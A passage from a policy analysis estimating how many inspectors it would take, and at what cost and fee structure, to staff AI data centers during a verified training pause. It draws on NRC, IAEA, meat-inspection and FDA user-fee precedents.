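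| What changes | Range | Inspectors on the rota |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 50 to 350 | 750 to 5,250 |
| Posts per site | 1 to 6 | 495 to 2,970 |
| Hours on duty per inspector | 1,782 to 1,481 | 1,460 to 1,760 |
| Pair rule | Rovers only, or everyone | 1,980 or 2,970 |
| Sites switched off | All of them | 198 |

The number of sites affects the total most, closely followed by the number of posts. Both are mostly policy choices. Varying the relief factor, which gets the most attention in staffing manuals, across its whole plausible range changes the total by only about 20%.

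Lowering the size threshold increases the number of inspectors much more than anything in the table. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify AI agreements, cites an estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, about the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Three posts at each would take between 5,000 and 20,000 inspectors. The estimate above 0.1 MW is 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, which would take 150,000 to 450,000 inspectors for the same coverage. These counts are from 2023. They include data centers of every kind, so the number with enough AI chips to matter is smaller. But the review also says the count above 10 MW is probably too low, because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites.

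Merging small clusters, as the MIRI draft proposes, would reduce the number of inspectors needed. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips and three posts each would need 300 inspectors. If their owners moved the chips into one building, 15 would be enough.

A running site needs seven times as many inspectors as one that is shut down. If a pause began with a shutdown, as David (in Somerville) expects, the workforce would start small and grow as sites reopened. Inspectorates usually start large and shrink as their equipment improves.

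### Does inspection scale?

Ansari rates physical inspection as usable now but argues that it is too labor-intensive for continuous monitoring. *Verification for International AI Governance* likewise identifies scale as the main remaining problem with human inspectors, because millions of AI chips are already in use.

If two inspectors spend 15 minutes on each chip, checking all of the world's roughly 32 million H100-equivalents once would take 16 million hours of work, or about 9,100 inspectors working for a year. Checking them every month would take about 110,000 inspectors.

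Random sampling removes most of that work. The 7,400 checks a year that would probably reveal 10,000 missing chips worldwide would take 3,700 hours, or two people's annual work before travel. A first count at a new site is also manageable if inspectors only scan each server's label. At a minute per server, a team of six working in pairs would count an average site's 20,000 or so eight-chip servers in just under three weeks. The Oxford report also describes its plan of one full check followed by occasional visits as feasible with a reasonable number of inspectors.

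That plan doesn't provide continuous coverage, though, so the number of people needed to keep someone there all night still matters. The totals for large sites are ordinary by the standards of existing inspectorates. The NRC has about 1,580 employees working directly on its mission, not counting management and support, to regulate 95 power reactors along with fuel plants and other users of nuclear material. Three posts at each of the 99 AI sites would take about a third more people, though that total includes management and support. It comes to 21 people per site, slightly fewer than the roughly 25 that the NRC budgets for each nuclear plant. Each site's rota would need 15 people, about as many as a large hog slaughterhouse needs for two shifts.

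An international body would need about 4,300 people to staff three posts at 200 sites, many times the staff of the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague. Governments have never built an arms control inspectorate of that size. They could start with a smaller one that kept one inspector on duty at each site, or they could let each country's own regulator staff the posts while a small international team made surprise visits. The second option would be weak against a cheating government, but it could work for a pause by companies.

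So the objection holds for small clusters and for inspecting chips one by one, but it doesn't rule out keeping inspectors permanently at a few hundred large sites. However, hiring more inspectors can't make up for missing or poor equipment, because their job at a working site is to protect the cables, taps and cameras that the monitoring relies on.

### How fast could an inspectorate hire and train?

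The best precedent, the US On-Site Inspection Agency, took five months to prepare for its first inspections. The Defense Department created it on January 26, 1988, to run the American side of the INF missile treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and inspections began on July 1. The Federation's *Setting Up An Agency* reports that the first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, took over on February 1, and that the agency had identified 200 inspectors and escorts by mid-March. Most of them took a short course taught by the treaty's negotiators and other specialists, and mock inspections followed in April. By late May, 300 government employees had been practicing for three months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*.

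The contractors who ran the equipment at Votkinsk learned the job even faster. The first arrived in mid-August, and a month later all 23 had finished their initial training on site. Their work resembled a night inspector's, with a short list of things to watch and clear rules for what to do.

This speed soon left the agency badly short of support and logistics staff, and its people routinely worked 60 to 70 hours a week that spring. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), a review of the treaty by Congress's auditors, concluded that a government should find and hire trained inspectors four to six months before a treaty takes effect, and should fund the start-up before ratification.

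An AI inspectorate could struggle to match that pace. Lajoie's team chiefs were officers the armed forces could reassign, most with at least 15 years of service and fluent Russian. No government employs a comparable pool of people who know AI data centers. Most people with that knowledge work for the companies that would be inspected or for their suppliers. The NRC, which recruits through the ordinary civil service process, has lately hired far more slowly than Lajoie's agency did.

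The hardest staff to find would be the visiting chip specialists and the reviewers of workload records, about 125 in all for 99 sites. Duty inspectors need security experience and basic data center knowledge, and they could probably learn the rest in a month or two. An inspectorate should recruit the specialists and reviewers first, and borrowing some from national laboratories or universities would be quicker than hiring.

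If the inspectorate could recruit 200 people every six weeks, as Lajoie's agency did at the start, and took another 15 weeks to prepare each group, it could have two residents at each of 99 closed sites in about five months. Recruiting all 1,485 inspectors for three posts at every site would take 45 weeks, so the last of them would start work about fourteen months after the program began. With one inspector always on duty at each site, all 99 could be covered in about seven months.

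That gives a developer a reason to accept the lean design at first, because its data centers could reopen sooner. Each group of 200 can cover 40 sites with one inspector on duty, but only 13 with three. The inspectorate could begin with one post per site and add the others as more recruits finished training, starting at the largest sites, where a forbidden run would take the least time.

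## What would it cost each year?

Keeping three inspectors on duty around the clock at each of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list would cost roughly $1.3 billion a year, including equipment and lost computing time. Staff account for a little over half of that. If the developers switched the sites off, the cost would be closer to $140 million. With six inspectors on duty at each site and expensive equipment, it could reach $4.6 billion. Nobody has published a budget for such a program. The staff costs are based on good evidence from existing agencies, but several of the other figures are assumptions.

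### The price at the NRC's hourly rate

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges companies $337 an hour for its inspectors' time in fiscal 2026. At that rate, staffing one post for all 8,760 hours of the year would cost about $2.95 million, and staffing three posts at each of 99 sites would cost $877 million.

These figures don't need a relief factor. The NRC divides its yearly costs by the hours its staff spend on direct work, so the rate already covers their leave, holidays and training. It breaks down roughly as follows:

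- $154 pays the salaries and benefits of the people who do the direct work, such as inspectors and license reviewers.
- $49 goes to program support, which means supervisors, administrative assistants, travel and training courses.
- $133 goes to agency support, which includes the commissioners' offices, computer systems, finance, personnel and the inspector general.

The rate leaves out contractors, whose work the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally bills separately. The NRC's *FY 2026 Proposed Fee Rule Work Papers* show about $105 million of such work, equal to 13% of the costs in the rate. An AI inspectorate would probably use contractors too, for instance to test chips in a laboratory.

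The $877 million also covers only the people on watch. The previous section's estimate included 149 visiting specialists and remote analysts. At the NRC's full cost of almost $500,000 a year per direct employee, they would add $74 million. That would bring the total to about $950 million, slightly less than the NRC's entire fiscal 2026 budget of $971.5 million.

That figure is probably too high for an inspectorate attached to an existing agency. The NRC's rate rose from $318 this year mainly because the agency lost about 121 direct staff while agency support hardly changed, so each remaining inspector now carries a larger share of head office costs. An established agency that took on hundreds of AI inspectors would spread those costs over more staff, since it wouldn't need a second inspector general or payroll system. At about $203 an hour, which covers only direct pay and program support,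 three posts at 99 sites would cost about $530 million a year. A new agency could not expect that saving because it would have to build its own head office.

### Building the cost up from salaries

The other way to estimate the program's cost is to start with inspectors' pay. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors make $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior frontier machine learning engineers may make $500,000 to $3 million.

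The full cost of an inspector includes benefits and support as well as pay. The NRC's work papers show about $197 million a year in non-pay support spending, or about $70,000 for each of its nearly 2,800 employees. If benefits add another $40,000, a generalist inspector costs $190,000 to $240,000 a year, and a machine learning engineer costs at least $610,000.

Staffing three posts at each of 99 sites takes about 2,120 people. The table shows how the annual cost changes with the number who earn a machine learning engineer's salary, with everyone else earning $130,000.

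| Who earns a machine learning salary | How many | Total at $500,000 each | Total at $3 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | $510 million | $510 million |
| Visiting specialists and reviewers of workload records | 125 | $555 million | $870 million |
| Those, plus one of the three posts at every site | 620 | $740 million | $2.3 billion |
| Those, plus all three posts at every site | 1,610 | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion |

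Paying the generalists $80,000 instead of $130,000 would lower the total in the second row by only about $100 million. Putting machine learning engineers on watch would cost far more than that, and the job doesn't need their skills.

Even the second row is a high estimate. Most of the 125 are chip specialists and investigators, who don't earn frontier AI salaries, and only about 25 would review workload records. If those 25 earned $3 million and the others $500,000, the total would be about $620 million. A government would struggle to pay any inspector $3 million, so it would probably hire people for less and lose some of them to the companies.

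If 15% of the 25 reviewers left each year, paying each of them $500,000 a year during a two-year ban on working for AI companies would cost the inspectorate only about $4 million a year in total.

The same coverage would cost about $555 million a year by the salary method and about $950 million at the NRC's rate. Part of the gap is due to higher pay at the NRC, where reactor staff cost about $229,000 each in salary and benefits, compared with $170,000 for the generalists here. The rest comes mostly from support staff. For every 100 people doing direct work, the NRC has about 68 supervisors, administrators and head office staff, while the previous section allowed for 30 supervisors, trainees and managers. A new inspectorate would probably cost something between the two, and $750 million is a reasonable middle figure. Neither method includes extra pay for nights and weekends, but a 10% premium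 on the rota's salaries would add less than $20 million.

### Equipment, secure rooms and clearances

The best available cost estimate for monitoring equipment comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project for a verified US-China slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, report that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

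Those two estimates are consistent. In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a frontier data center typically costs $44 billion to build per gigawatt of server power. At that price, the 15.7 GW on its current list would cost about $690 billion. Between 0.1% and 1% of that is $0.7 billion to $6.9 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, it costs $140 million to $1.4 billion a year. The upper figure is more than the whole cost of the inspectors.

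The estimate may be too low, because some of this equipment doesn't exist yet and early versions of new hardware often cost more than expected. But Plan A has to satisfy two rival governments, whereas a pause by a few companies could start with cheaper tools.

The operator would also have to store the traffic that passes through the network taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates the storage cost for a cluster that sends out 200 million tokens (fragments of words) every second, assuming that each token leaves in its own 200-byte packet. A year of this traffic would take up 1,260 petabytes, or 45,000 hard drives. At €500 each, the drives would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of a data center that size.

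This figure is deliberately pessimistic. A token of text takes only about four bytes, so an operator that kept the text without the packaging would need about 900 drives, costing €450,000. The taps would then have to record the text in the same form.

Secure rooms and security clearances are harder to price because they depend on how much secret material inspectors would see. If each of the 99 working sites needs one secure room that costs $2 million to build and equip, the rooms would cost about $40 million a year over five years. If a clearance costs $10,000 a person, clearing 2,120 people and then their replacements would cost about $7 million a year. Both unit costs are guesses, but they could be several times too low without changing the total much. The main cost of clearances is the salaries of recruits waiting for them, which are already counted because the headcount includes trainees.

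### What it costs to interrupt a data center

Inspections can also take computing time away from the operator. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a typical 1 GW AI data center costs about $8.5 billion a year, including the purchase price of the chips and buildings, spread over their useful lives, and the cost of capital. The estimate ranges from $7 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts seven years to $13 billion if it lasts three. At $8.5 billion a year, one idle day wastes about $23 million.

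An idle site saves some money on electricity, but not much by comparison. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts operating costs at only about $1 billion a year for a gigawatt, and construction at $35 billion to $60 billion. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100 MW data center a year late costs its owner more than $500 million over the site's life. That is about $1.4 million a day, compared with $2.3 million in Epoch's model.

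Checking a random sample of chips costs almost nothing on this scale. At the largest site, 339 checks a year, each taking 100 chips out of use for a day, would cost about $670,000 in lost chip time.

Delaying repairs until the day shift would also cost less than staffing a night post just to approve them. The largest site might replace 18 chips a day. If each replacement waited an extra 12 hours and kept an eight-chip server idle, the operator would lose about $500,000 a year, compared with $2.95 million for a night post.

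Shutting a site down for its first full count would be much more expensive. The average site on Epoch's list has about 159 MW, and each idle day there costs $3.7 million. If all 99 sites stopped for the roughly 20 days a six-person team needs to count an average site, the loss would be about $7 billion. Inspectors should therefore scan the labels while the servers are running, or close one hall at a time.

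The largest potential cost is a small but permanent slowdown in computing. Operators might have to set chips aside to rerun past work, use software that gives repeatable answers, or do without some fast cables. The sites on Epoch's list cost their owners about $133 billion a year, so losing 1% of their capacity would cost about $1.3 billion. That exceeds the cost of three inspectors at every site, even at the NRC's rate. The equipment therefore needs to work without slowing the sites much, and an extra inspector is worth paying for if that avoids even a modest loss of computing time.

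Leaving sites idle during the pause is a separate cost. If developers switched off all 99 sites, they would still pay well over $100 billion a year for unused chips and buildings, with or without inspections.

### How the cost compares with the size of the site

Three posts cost $8.9 million a year at the NRC's rate, whatever the size of the site. For a large data center this is a trivial expense. The average site on Epoch's list would cost about $7 billion to build, so a year of inspectors adds a little over 0.1%. (Epoch's average across its list is somewhat lower, at $38 billion per gigawatt, but that makes little difference.)

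Smaller sites are another matter, as the table shows. The yearly cost of each site comes from Epoch's $8.5 million per megawatt.

| Site | IT power | Yearly cost of owning and running it | Three posts as a share of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest, Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | $10.6 billion | 0.08% |
| Average on Epoch's list | 159 MW | $1.35 billion | 0.7% |
| About 32,000 H100s | 45 MW | $380 million | 2.3% |
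| About 5,000 H100s | 7 MW | $60 million | 15% |

Colossus 2 would probably need more than three posts, but even ten would cost less than 0.3% of the site's cost. At a site with 5,000 chips, three posts would be a heavy financial burden, which strengthens the case for merging small clusters. The size threshold therefore affects the cost per chip as well as the number of inspectors. Below about 50 MW, round-the-clock staffing starts to look like worse value than cameras and surprise visits.

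### Baker's comparison with nuclear inspections

The closest published comparison is Baker's from 2023, which compares AI chip inspections with IAEA inspections on three measures but does not estimate a budget or headcount.

**Number of inspections.** The IAEA carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year. Baker found estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide, so that many inspections would allow about three or more visits to each one per year.

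The IAEA checked about 25,000 seals a year and, by Baker's estimate, about 140,000 other items. Baker supposed that the world had 2.5 billion AI chips and that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would then have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching it. That is about a third to three and a half times as many items as the IAEA examines, in a world economy at least as large.

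**Lost output.** If each nuclear facility loses two days of production a year to inspections, the world loses about 0.002% of its output, since nuclear energy sales make up about 0.4% of gross world product. For AI, Baker estimated a loss of 0.006%, three times as much, assuming that chips produced everything in the world economy and that each check took 100 chips out of use for a day.

Baker concluded that the direct costs would be lower than the IAEA's or roughly similar (less than ten times as large), but warned that the calculations were extremely rough.

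Some of Baker's assumptions have held up. A range of 200 to 350 qualifying AI sites fits within Baker's 100 to 1,000. The world has about 32 million H100-equivalents, far fewer than 2.5 billion, so inspectors would have fewer chips to sample. Baker's assumed violation of 10,000 chips for a year was also a reasonable guess, since a run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, or roughly 8,000 for a year. Baker's reference point was Google's PaLM model, which used 6,000 chips over two months. A limit of 10^25 operations would require about ten times as many checks, still well within Baker's range.

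The assumption that chips would have built-in features for verifying their use has not held up. Without those features, checking a working site requires people on watch, and none of the three measures counts them.

Staffing three posts around the clock at one site takes 3,285 eight-hour shifts a year. That is about 66 times the IAEA's average cap for a reactor, and slightly more than its cap for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant based on yearly throughput. Baker's result is still a fair guide to the cost of counting and sampling chips, but it is of little use for estimating the cost of keeping inspectors on site permanently.

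### Low, middle and high cases

All three cases cover the 99 sites on Epoch's list, with equipment and secure rooms spread over five years.

| Yearly cost | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Sites switched off, two residents each | Sites working, three posts each | Sites working, six posts each |
| Staff | $100 million | $750 million | $1.83 billion |
| Monitoring equipment | $40 million | $410 million | $1.38 billion |
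| Secure rooms and clearances | about $1 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Lost computing time | none | $130 million | $1.33 billion |
| **Total** | **$140 million** | **$1.3 billion** | **$4.6 billion** |

The low case includes about 420 people at $240,000 each and $2 million of cameras, meters and seals per site. The middle case uses the midpoint of the two staffing estimates, equipment worth 0.3% of construction cost, and a 0.1% loss of computing capacity. The high case uses the rate the NRC charges for staff, equipment worth 1% of construction cost, and a 1% loss of computing capacity.

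The middle total is about 1% of what the sites cost their owners each year, and the high total is about 3.4%. The middle total is also about 1.4 times the NRC's whole budget.

The choices that affect the total cost most have little to do with salaries. A worldwide program covering 200 sites of the same average size would cost about twice as much in every column. Cutting the middle case from three posts to one would save only about a third, or $450 million, because the costs of equipment and lost computing time would remain. With fewer people on site, the equipment might also have to be better.

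First-year costs would differ considerably from those in the table. An inspectorate would have to spend about $2 billion on equipment in the middle case before that equipment reduced any night work. Staff costs would be lower at first, since hiring for three posts at every site would take more than a year.

If one company paused, inspections would cost about $13.5 million a year per site in the middle case. A developer with ten average sites would need a budget of roughly $135 million a year, plus a little more because a small program still needs its own analysts and head office.

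## Should developers pay through fees?

Developers should probably pay most of the cost of inspection. Their sites create the need for inspectors, and the bill would be small next to what the sites cost to run. But fees wouldn't protect an inspectorate from budget politics, because Congress decides how much most fee-funded agencies may spend, and a president can shrink an agency's staff while the companies keep paying.

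In the middle cost case, fees would need to recover about $1.21 billion a year for the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list. This leaves out $130 million of the full $1.3 billion, which is lost computing time that operators would already bear.

### How the NRC bills nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a budget of $971.5 million for fiscal 2026. Congress exempts $152.6 million of that (16%), which taxpayers cover, and the agency must recover nearly all the rest from the companies it regulates. The exempt items include homeland security work, preparation for new kinds of reactor, a fee exemption for nonprofit schools and discounts for small firms.

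The agency collects the other $818.8 million in two ways. It charges by the hour for work on a particular company's license or plant, including inspections, which should bring in $188.2 million. It then divides whatever remains among the license holders as annual fees. For power reactors the sum goes like this:

1. The budget for operating reactors is $682.4 million.
2. Expected hourly charges cover $158.6 million of that, which leaves $523.8 million.
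3. A share of waste and transport costs, with small billing adjustments, brings the total to $527.6 million.
4. Dividing by 95 reactors gives $5.554 million each.

Every large reactor pays the same annual fee, whatever its size, plus $325,000 toward the oversight of spent fuel. A plant with two reactors owes about $11.8 million a year before any hourly charges. The minimum 2,018 hours of inspection at a site would add only about $680,000, at $337 an hour. Most of what a plant pays therefore funds the agency's other work.

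The annual fee covers whatever the hourly charges don't, so the NRC doesn't make money by padding its hours or lose money by inspecting less. It expected hourly income to fall by $17 million this year, partly because of the government shutdown, and the annual fee made up the difference. One plant can still save money if inspectors spend less time there, but the plants as a group cannot.

### Who pays for meat, drug and nuclear inspection

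Taxpayers pay for ordinary meat inspection. By law, slaughterhouses pay only for overtime and holiday work, at $89.68 and $106.32 an hour respectively, according to the Food Safety and Inspection Service's *2026 Rate Changes for the Basetime, Overtime, Holiday, Laboratory Services* (2026). Overtime and holiday work made up about one in six of the 16.9 million hours the agency's staff worked in fiscal 2025.

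The government doesn't have to charge these fees, because the law says only that it "may" accept repayment. This year the Food Safety and Inspection Service kept its 2025 rates, although its formula gave a higher overtime rate of $97.04 an hour, because it doubted the formula and didn't want to burden the industry. On nearly three million hours, the difference is roughly $20 million a year. For fiscal 2026, small plants also get 30% off and very small ones 75%, according to the agency's *Constituent Update* (2026).

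If the government paid for one weekday shift at each data center and charged for nights, weekends and holidays, companies would pay for about 76% of the inspectors' hours. That is a much larger share than slaughterhouses pay under this kind of split, because data centers never close.

Meat grading, unlike meat inspection, is voluntary, and packers who want it pay for it under the Agricultural Marketing Service's *2026/2027 Rates Charged for AMS Services* (2026). If the law imposes an AI pause to protect the public, inspecting data centers resembles meat inspection. If a company pauses voluntarily and wants people to believe it, inspection is more like grading, because the company is buying credibility.

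Drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. In fiscal 2027, the fee for an application with clinical data will be $4.6 million, and the yearly program fee will be $416,857 (RAPS, *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*). Such fees supplied more than 70% of the FDA's budget for human drugs in fiscal 2025 (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*).

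International nuclear inspectors depend on governments for funding. The IAEA bases each member state's dues on the scale the United Nations uses, adjusted for differences in membership, and gives some states partial relief on the cost of safeguards. The operators of the inspected plants don't pay the agency directly.

### Three ways to bill an AI data center

The simplest design copies the NRC's annual fee for reactors. Splitting $1.21 billion evenly among 99 sites comes to $12.2 million each. A fee per megawatt would spread the same total over 15.7 GW of IT power, at about $77,000 a megawatt.

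Under hourly billing, developers would have to pay about $266 an hour to cover staff costs in the middle case. Those costs total $750 million for about 2.82 million hours, which include 26,280 hours on watch at each site and the time of 149 visiting specialists and remote analysts. A 50 MW site with three posts would then owe $7.6 million for staff.

A 1 GW site would have about ten buildings, if Abilene is a guide, and would need three roving inspectors instead of one, bringing the total to five posts and $12.2 million. Each site would also pay for its own monitoring equipment and secure room, at about $1.8 million a year for the smaller site and $27 million for the larger.

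| Design | 1 GW site | Share of its yearly cost | 50 MW site | Share of its yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee per site | $12.2 million | 0.14% | $12.2 million | 2.9% |
| Fee per megawatt | $77 million | 0.9% | $3.9 million | 0.9% |
| Hourly billing, with equipment at cost | $39 million | 0.5% | $9.4 million | 2.2% |

The yearly cost in the table is Epoch's estimate of $8.5 million per megawatt for owning and running a site. Hourly billing comes closest to charging each site what it costs to inspect. Under a flat fee, small sites subsidize large ones, and under a fee per megawatt it's the other way round.

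### How owners would respond

A flat fee per site rewards owners for combining sites on paper. Google would owe $36.7 million if its three campuses around Omaha counted as three sites and $12.2 million if they counted as one, although inspectors would drive just as far between them. The flat fee also gives owners a reason to put more chips in fewer places, which is good for inspection.

A fee per megawatt would lead to disputes over how many megawatts to charge for. Cleanview's figure for Colossus 2 is 590 MW higher than Epoch's, a difference of $45 million a year at $77,000 per megawatt. The inspectors' own meters could settle such disputes. The fee would also charge sites with older or weaker chips more for the same computing capacity, which is harder to justify. Zhangbei and Dalton have almost the same computing capacity, but Zhangbei would pay $13 million a year and Dalton $2.2 million.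 Charging about $76 a year for each H100-equivalent would raise the same total across all sites, and Zhangbei and Dalton would each pay just under $2.5 million.

Hourly billing gives owners a reason to make inspectors' work easy, with tidy cabling and good records, but also to press for fewer posts. Each post costs $2.3 million a year, which is 0.03% of yearly costs for a 1 GW site and 0.5% for a 50 MW site, so the pressure to cut hours would probably come from smaller companies.

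All three designs give owners a reason to stay below the size threshold. If inspection begins at 45 MW, the owner of a 50 MW site could move 6 MW elsewhere and owe nothing. Those 6 MW cost about $51 million a year to own and run, and the owner would save nearly a quarter of that under a flat fee, or about 8% under a fee per megawatt. An owner planning a 160 MW campus could likewise build four 40 MW sites. Splitting the campus would probably cost more than the $12 million saved, which is less than 1% of the campus's annual cost, but the owner would also avoid having inspectors.

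The NRC has a rule against this kind of splitting. Its annual fee for small modular reactors rises with their thermal power, and the agency counts reactors on the same site together as a "bundled unit". Nobody operates such a reactor in the United States yet, so the rule is untested. An AI version would have to bundle by company, since the danger is a training run spread over many sites. Exempting the first 45 MW of each company's total across all sites would remove the sudden jump in the fee, and a company could not gain a second exemption by splitting its sites.

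The fee could also depend on what a site is doing. The NRC charges fuel plants according to the effort needed to regulate them, so a plant that handles highly enriched uranium pays $5.8 million a year and one that handles only low-enriched uranium pays $2 million. A closed reactor pays only the $325,000 fee. By the earlier estimates, inspecting a data center costs about $12.2 million a year when it is working and $1.4 million when it is switched off. Fees that reflected this difference would give a pausing developer a small extra reason to switch sites off.

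### Arguments for and against fees

The main argument for fees is that AI companies create the need for inspectors and can easily afford them. If taxpayers paid the $1.21 billion, the cost would be about $3.50 a year per American to check promises made by some of the world's richest companies. Fee revenue can also grow as more data centers are built. Epoch's list grew by three sites in a few days in November. At the flat rate, those sites would add $37 million a year in fees, while a fixed budget would have to cover them with no new money.

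Agencies that don't charge fees can be badly hurt when Congress or the president cuts spending. *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?*, a proposal on food additives, argues for fees on those grounds. The FDA reviews most food safety petitions without charging, and its food program lost 89 employees in recent federal cuts.

One argument against fees is that the public gets most of the benefit when inspectors prevent a dangerous training run, while the data center's owner gains little. The same reasoning supports public funding of meat inspection. The argument is weaker for AI because a few companies create nearly all of the risk, but it does apply to the search for undeclared data centers, since an unknown owner can't be billed.

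Fees can also burden small firms. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026) notes that the NRC itself found its fee rule has a significant economic impact on many small entities. To reduce the burden, the NRC leaves $10.4 million of small firms' costs to taxpayers. The FDA charges large makers of generic drugs $1.93 million a year and small ones $193,000, and gives small makers of medical devices a 75% discount. A fee that rises with computing capacity would give small firms most of this relief without special discounts.

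The most serious worry is that inspectors will go easy on the companies that fund them. An AI inspectorate would have few large payers, and under a fee per megawatt the five largest sites would provide 28% of its income, or about $340 million. If the pause were voluntary, a company could also stop paying by withdrawing its commitment. The inspectorate could require a deposit of two or three years' fees so that a developer couldn't threaten to cut off funding during an investigation.

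### What drug fees have done to the FDA

The best evidence on industry funding comes from the FDA. Under a 1992 law, drug companies paid for more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to act on 90% of applications by set deadlines. Since 1997, the deadline has been ten months for most drugs and six for urgent ones.

A 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine looked at 313 drugs. Of the 97 that the FDA approved within two months of a deadline, 14 (14%) later had severe safety problems, compared with 7 (3%) of the other 216, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The lead researcher, Daniel Carpenter, warned that nobody could tell whether the agency had rushed any particular drug.

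FDA officials objected to the result, and the numbers are small. Reviewers also take longer over drugs with mixed evidence, so risky drugs might cluster near the deadline even if nobody hurried.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, covered a longer period and compared drugs matched on other characteristics. They again found that approvals bunched just before the deadline, and that those drugs had more market withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They suspect that the last steps suffered, such as writing the warning label and planning how to manage a drug's risks. But they acknowledge that deadlines could do more good than harm if patients get useful drugs sooner.

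Neither study shows that money from industry corrupted the reviewers. An agency funded entirely by taxes might make the same mistakes under the same deadlines. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that drug safety might improve with less deadline pressure and steadier growth in the agency's resources.

The fees give companies a regular chance to influence the rules, because the law authorizing them expires every five years. The FDA and the industry negotiate the next version in private and produce a letter committing the agency to certain goals. The agency holds separate meetings for the public, but Ziaks and colleagues found that 45 of the 54 people they checked from the latest round had ties to the drug industry. They describe those meetings as mainly listening sessions.

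According to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, six rounds of user-fee laws have made reviews faster and relations between the FDA and drug companies more cooperative. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* cites research linking the repeated negotiations to weaker standards of evidence. Other changes in the same decades, including pressure from patients, could partly explain the weaker standards.

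Fees may also affect which duties an agency neglects. *Conflicting interpretations and FDA reputation*, a paper on the safety of breast implants, links the FDA's reliance on industry fees to weak monitoring of products already on sale, and argues that stable public funding would strengthen that monitoring. The argument is about incentives, and the paper does not test it by comparing funding systems.

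In an AI pause, the equivalent of a drug approval is permission to reopen a site or a decision that an alarm was false. An idle site of average size costs its owner $3.7 million a day, so companies would want deadlines for those decisions. A fee law shouldn't set any, but if Congress insists on one, a site should stay closed after a missed deadline until inspectors finish. Companies also shouldn't get to negotiate the number of inspector posts every few years in exchange for paying fees.

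Having fewer inspectors on the ground can change how companies behave, whoever pays for them. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that after a US bank regulator closed field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks in the same places.

### Why fees don't guarantee a budget

Congress sets the NRC's total budget each year, and the fees then repay most of it, so the NRC can't spend whatever it collects. The president signed the 2026 budget on January 23, nearly four months into the fiscal year. The new fee schedule took effect on August 17, six weeks before that year ended.

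The fees also did not protect staffing at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has lost far more people than it has hired. According to its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2026*, the agency cut 129 positions, or 4.4% of the total, after the government encouraged employees to resign. The annual fee for each reactor rose 4.4% in the same year, so reactor owners paid more even as the agency shrank.

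The pressure for cuts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came from the White House, which had ordered the agency to reduce its workforce. President Trump had also fired one of its commissioners. Companies did have influence, but not through the fees they pay. ProPublica reports that leaders of several nuclear startups saw drafts of the president's executive orders on nuclear power and could suggest changes. Funding the NRC entirely from taxes would not have prevented any of this.

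One of those orders also led the NRC to cap what it charges for certain reviews. Nuclear News' *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026) lists licenses, license renewals and design approvals among the work covered, but not routine inspections. A cap makes applicants' bills predictable. If Congress applied one to investigations at a data center, an operator could exhaust the cap by answering questions slowly.

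The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page lists September 2027 as the expiry date of the current drug fee law, after which the agency needs a new law to keep charging.

Congress could protect AI inspectors further by letting their agency spend the fees it collects without an annual vote, as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency does with fees from the national banks it supervises. The law could also set a minimum number of posts per site. A hostile president could still leave those posts empty, so the law would need the rule used in slaughterhouses, that work stops when no inspector is present.

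Fees are also a poor way to fund the inspectorate's start, because it would have to buy equipment and train staff before it had anything to bill for. Congress would have to provide or lend the first year's money.

### Who owes the fee when the developer rents

The NRC bills the license holder. A data center has no equivalent, and as many as three companies could be responsible for one site: the owner of the building, the owner of the chips and the developer using them.

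It is better to charge the owner of the chips than the owner of the building. The building's owner is the easiest to find, but it may be a colocation company that supplies only space, power and cooling. The chips' owner knows how many there are, decides who may use them, and would have to give inspectors the inventory anyway. It could pass the fee on to its customers in the price of renting the chips. The building's owner would only have to let inspectors in.

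Fees are harder to set at a shared site if only one tenant has promised to pause. At Colossus 2, the per-megawatt fee would total $96 million a year, so a tenant using a quarter of the chips would owe $24 million. Dividing the bill by usage makes sense when the law covers every tenant. But if one developer pauses voluntarily, it should pay the whole cost, since the inspectors are there only because of its promise and need the same posts however many chips it uses. The owner of the chips would also have to agree to the inspections, preferably before the developer signs the lease.

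Unpaid bills are unlikely to be a major problem. The meat inspection service recorded less than $50,000 of bad debt in fiscal 2025. An AI startup could still go bankrupt during a pause, so the law could make the chips' owner liable for any fees its tenants fail to pay.

### When a fee becomes a tax

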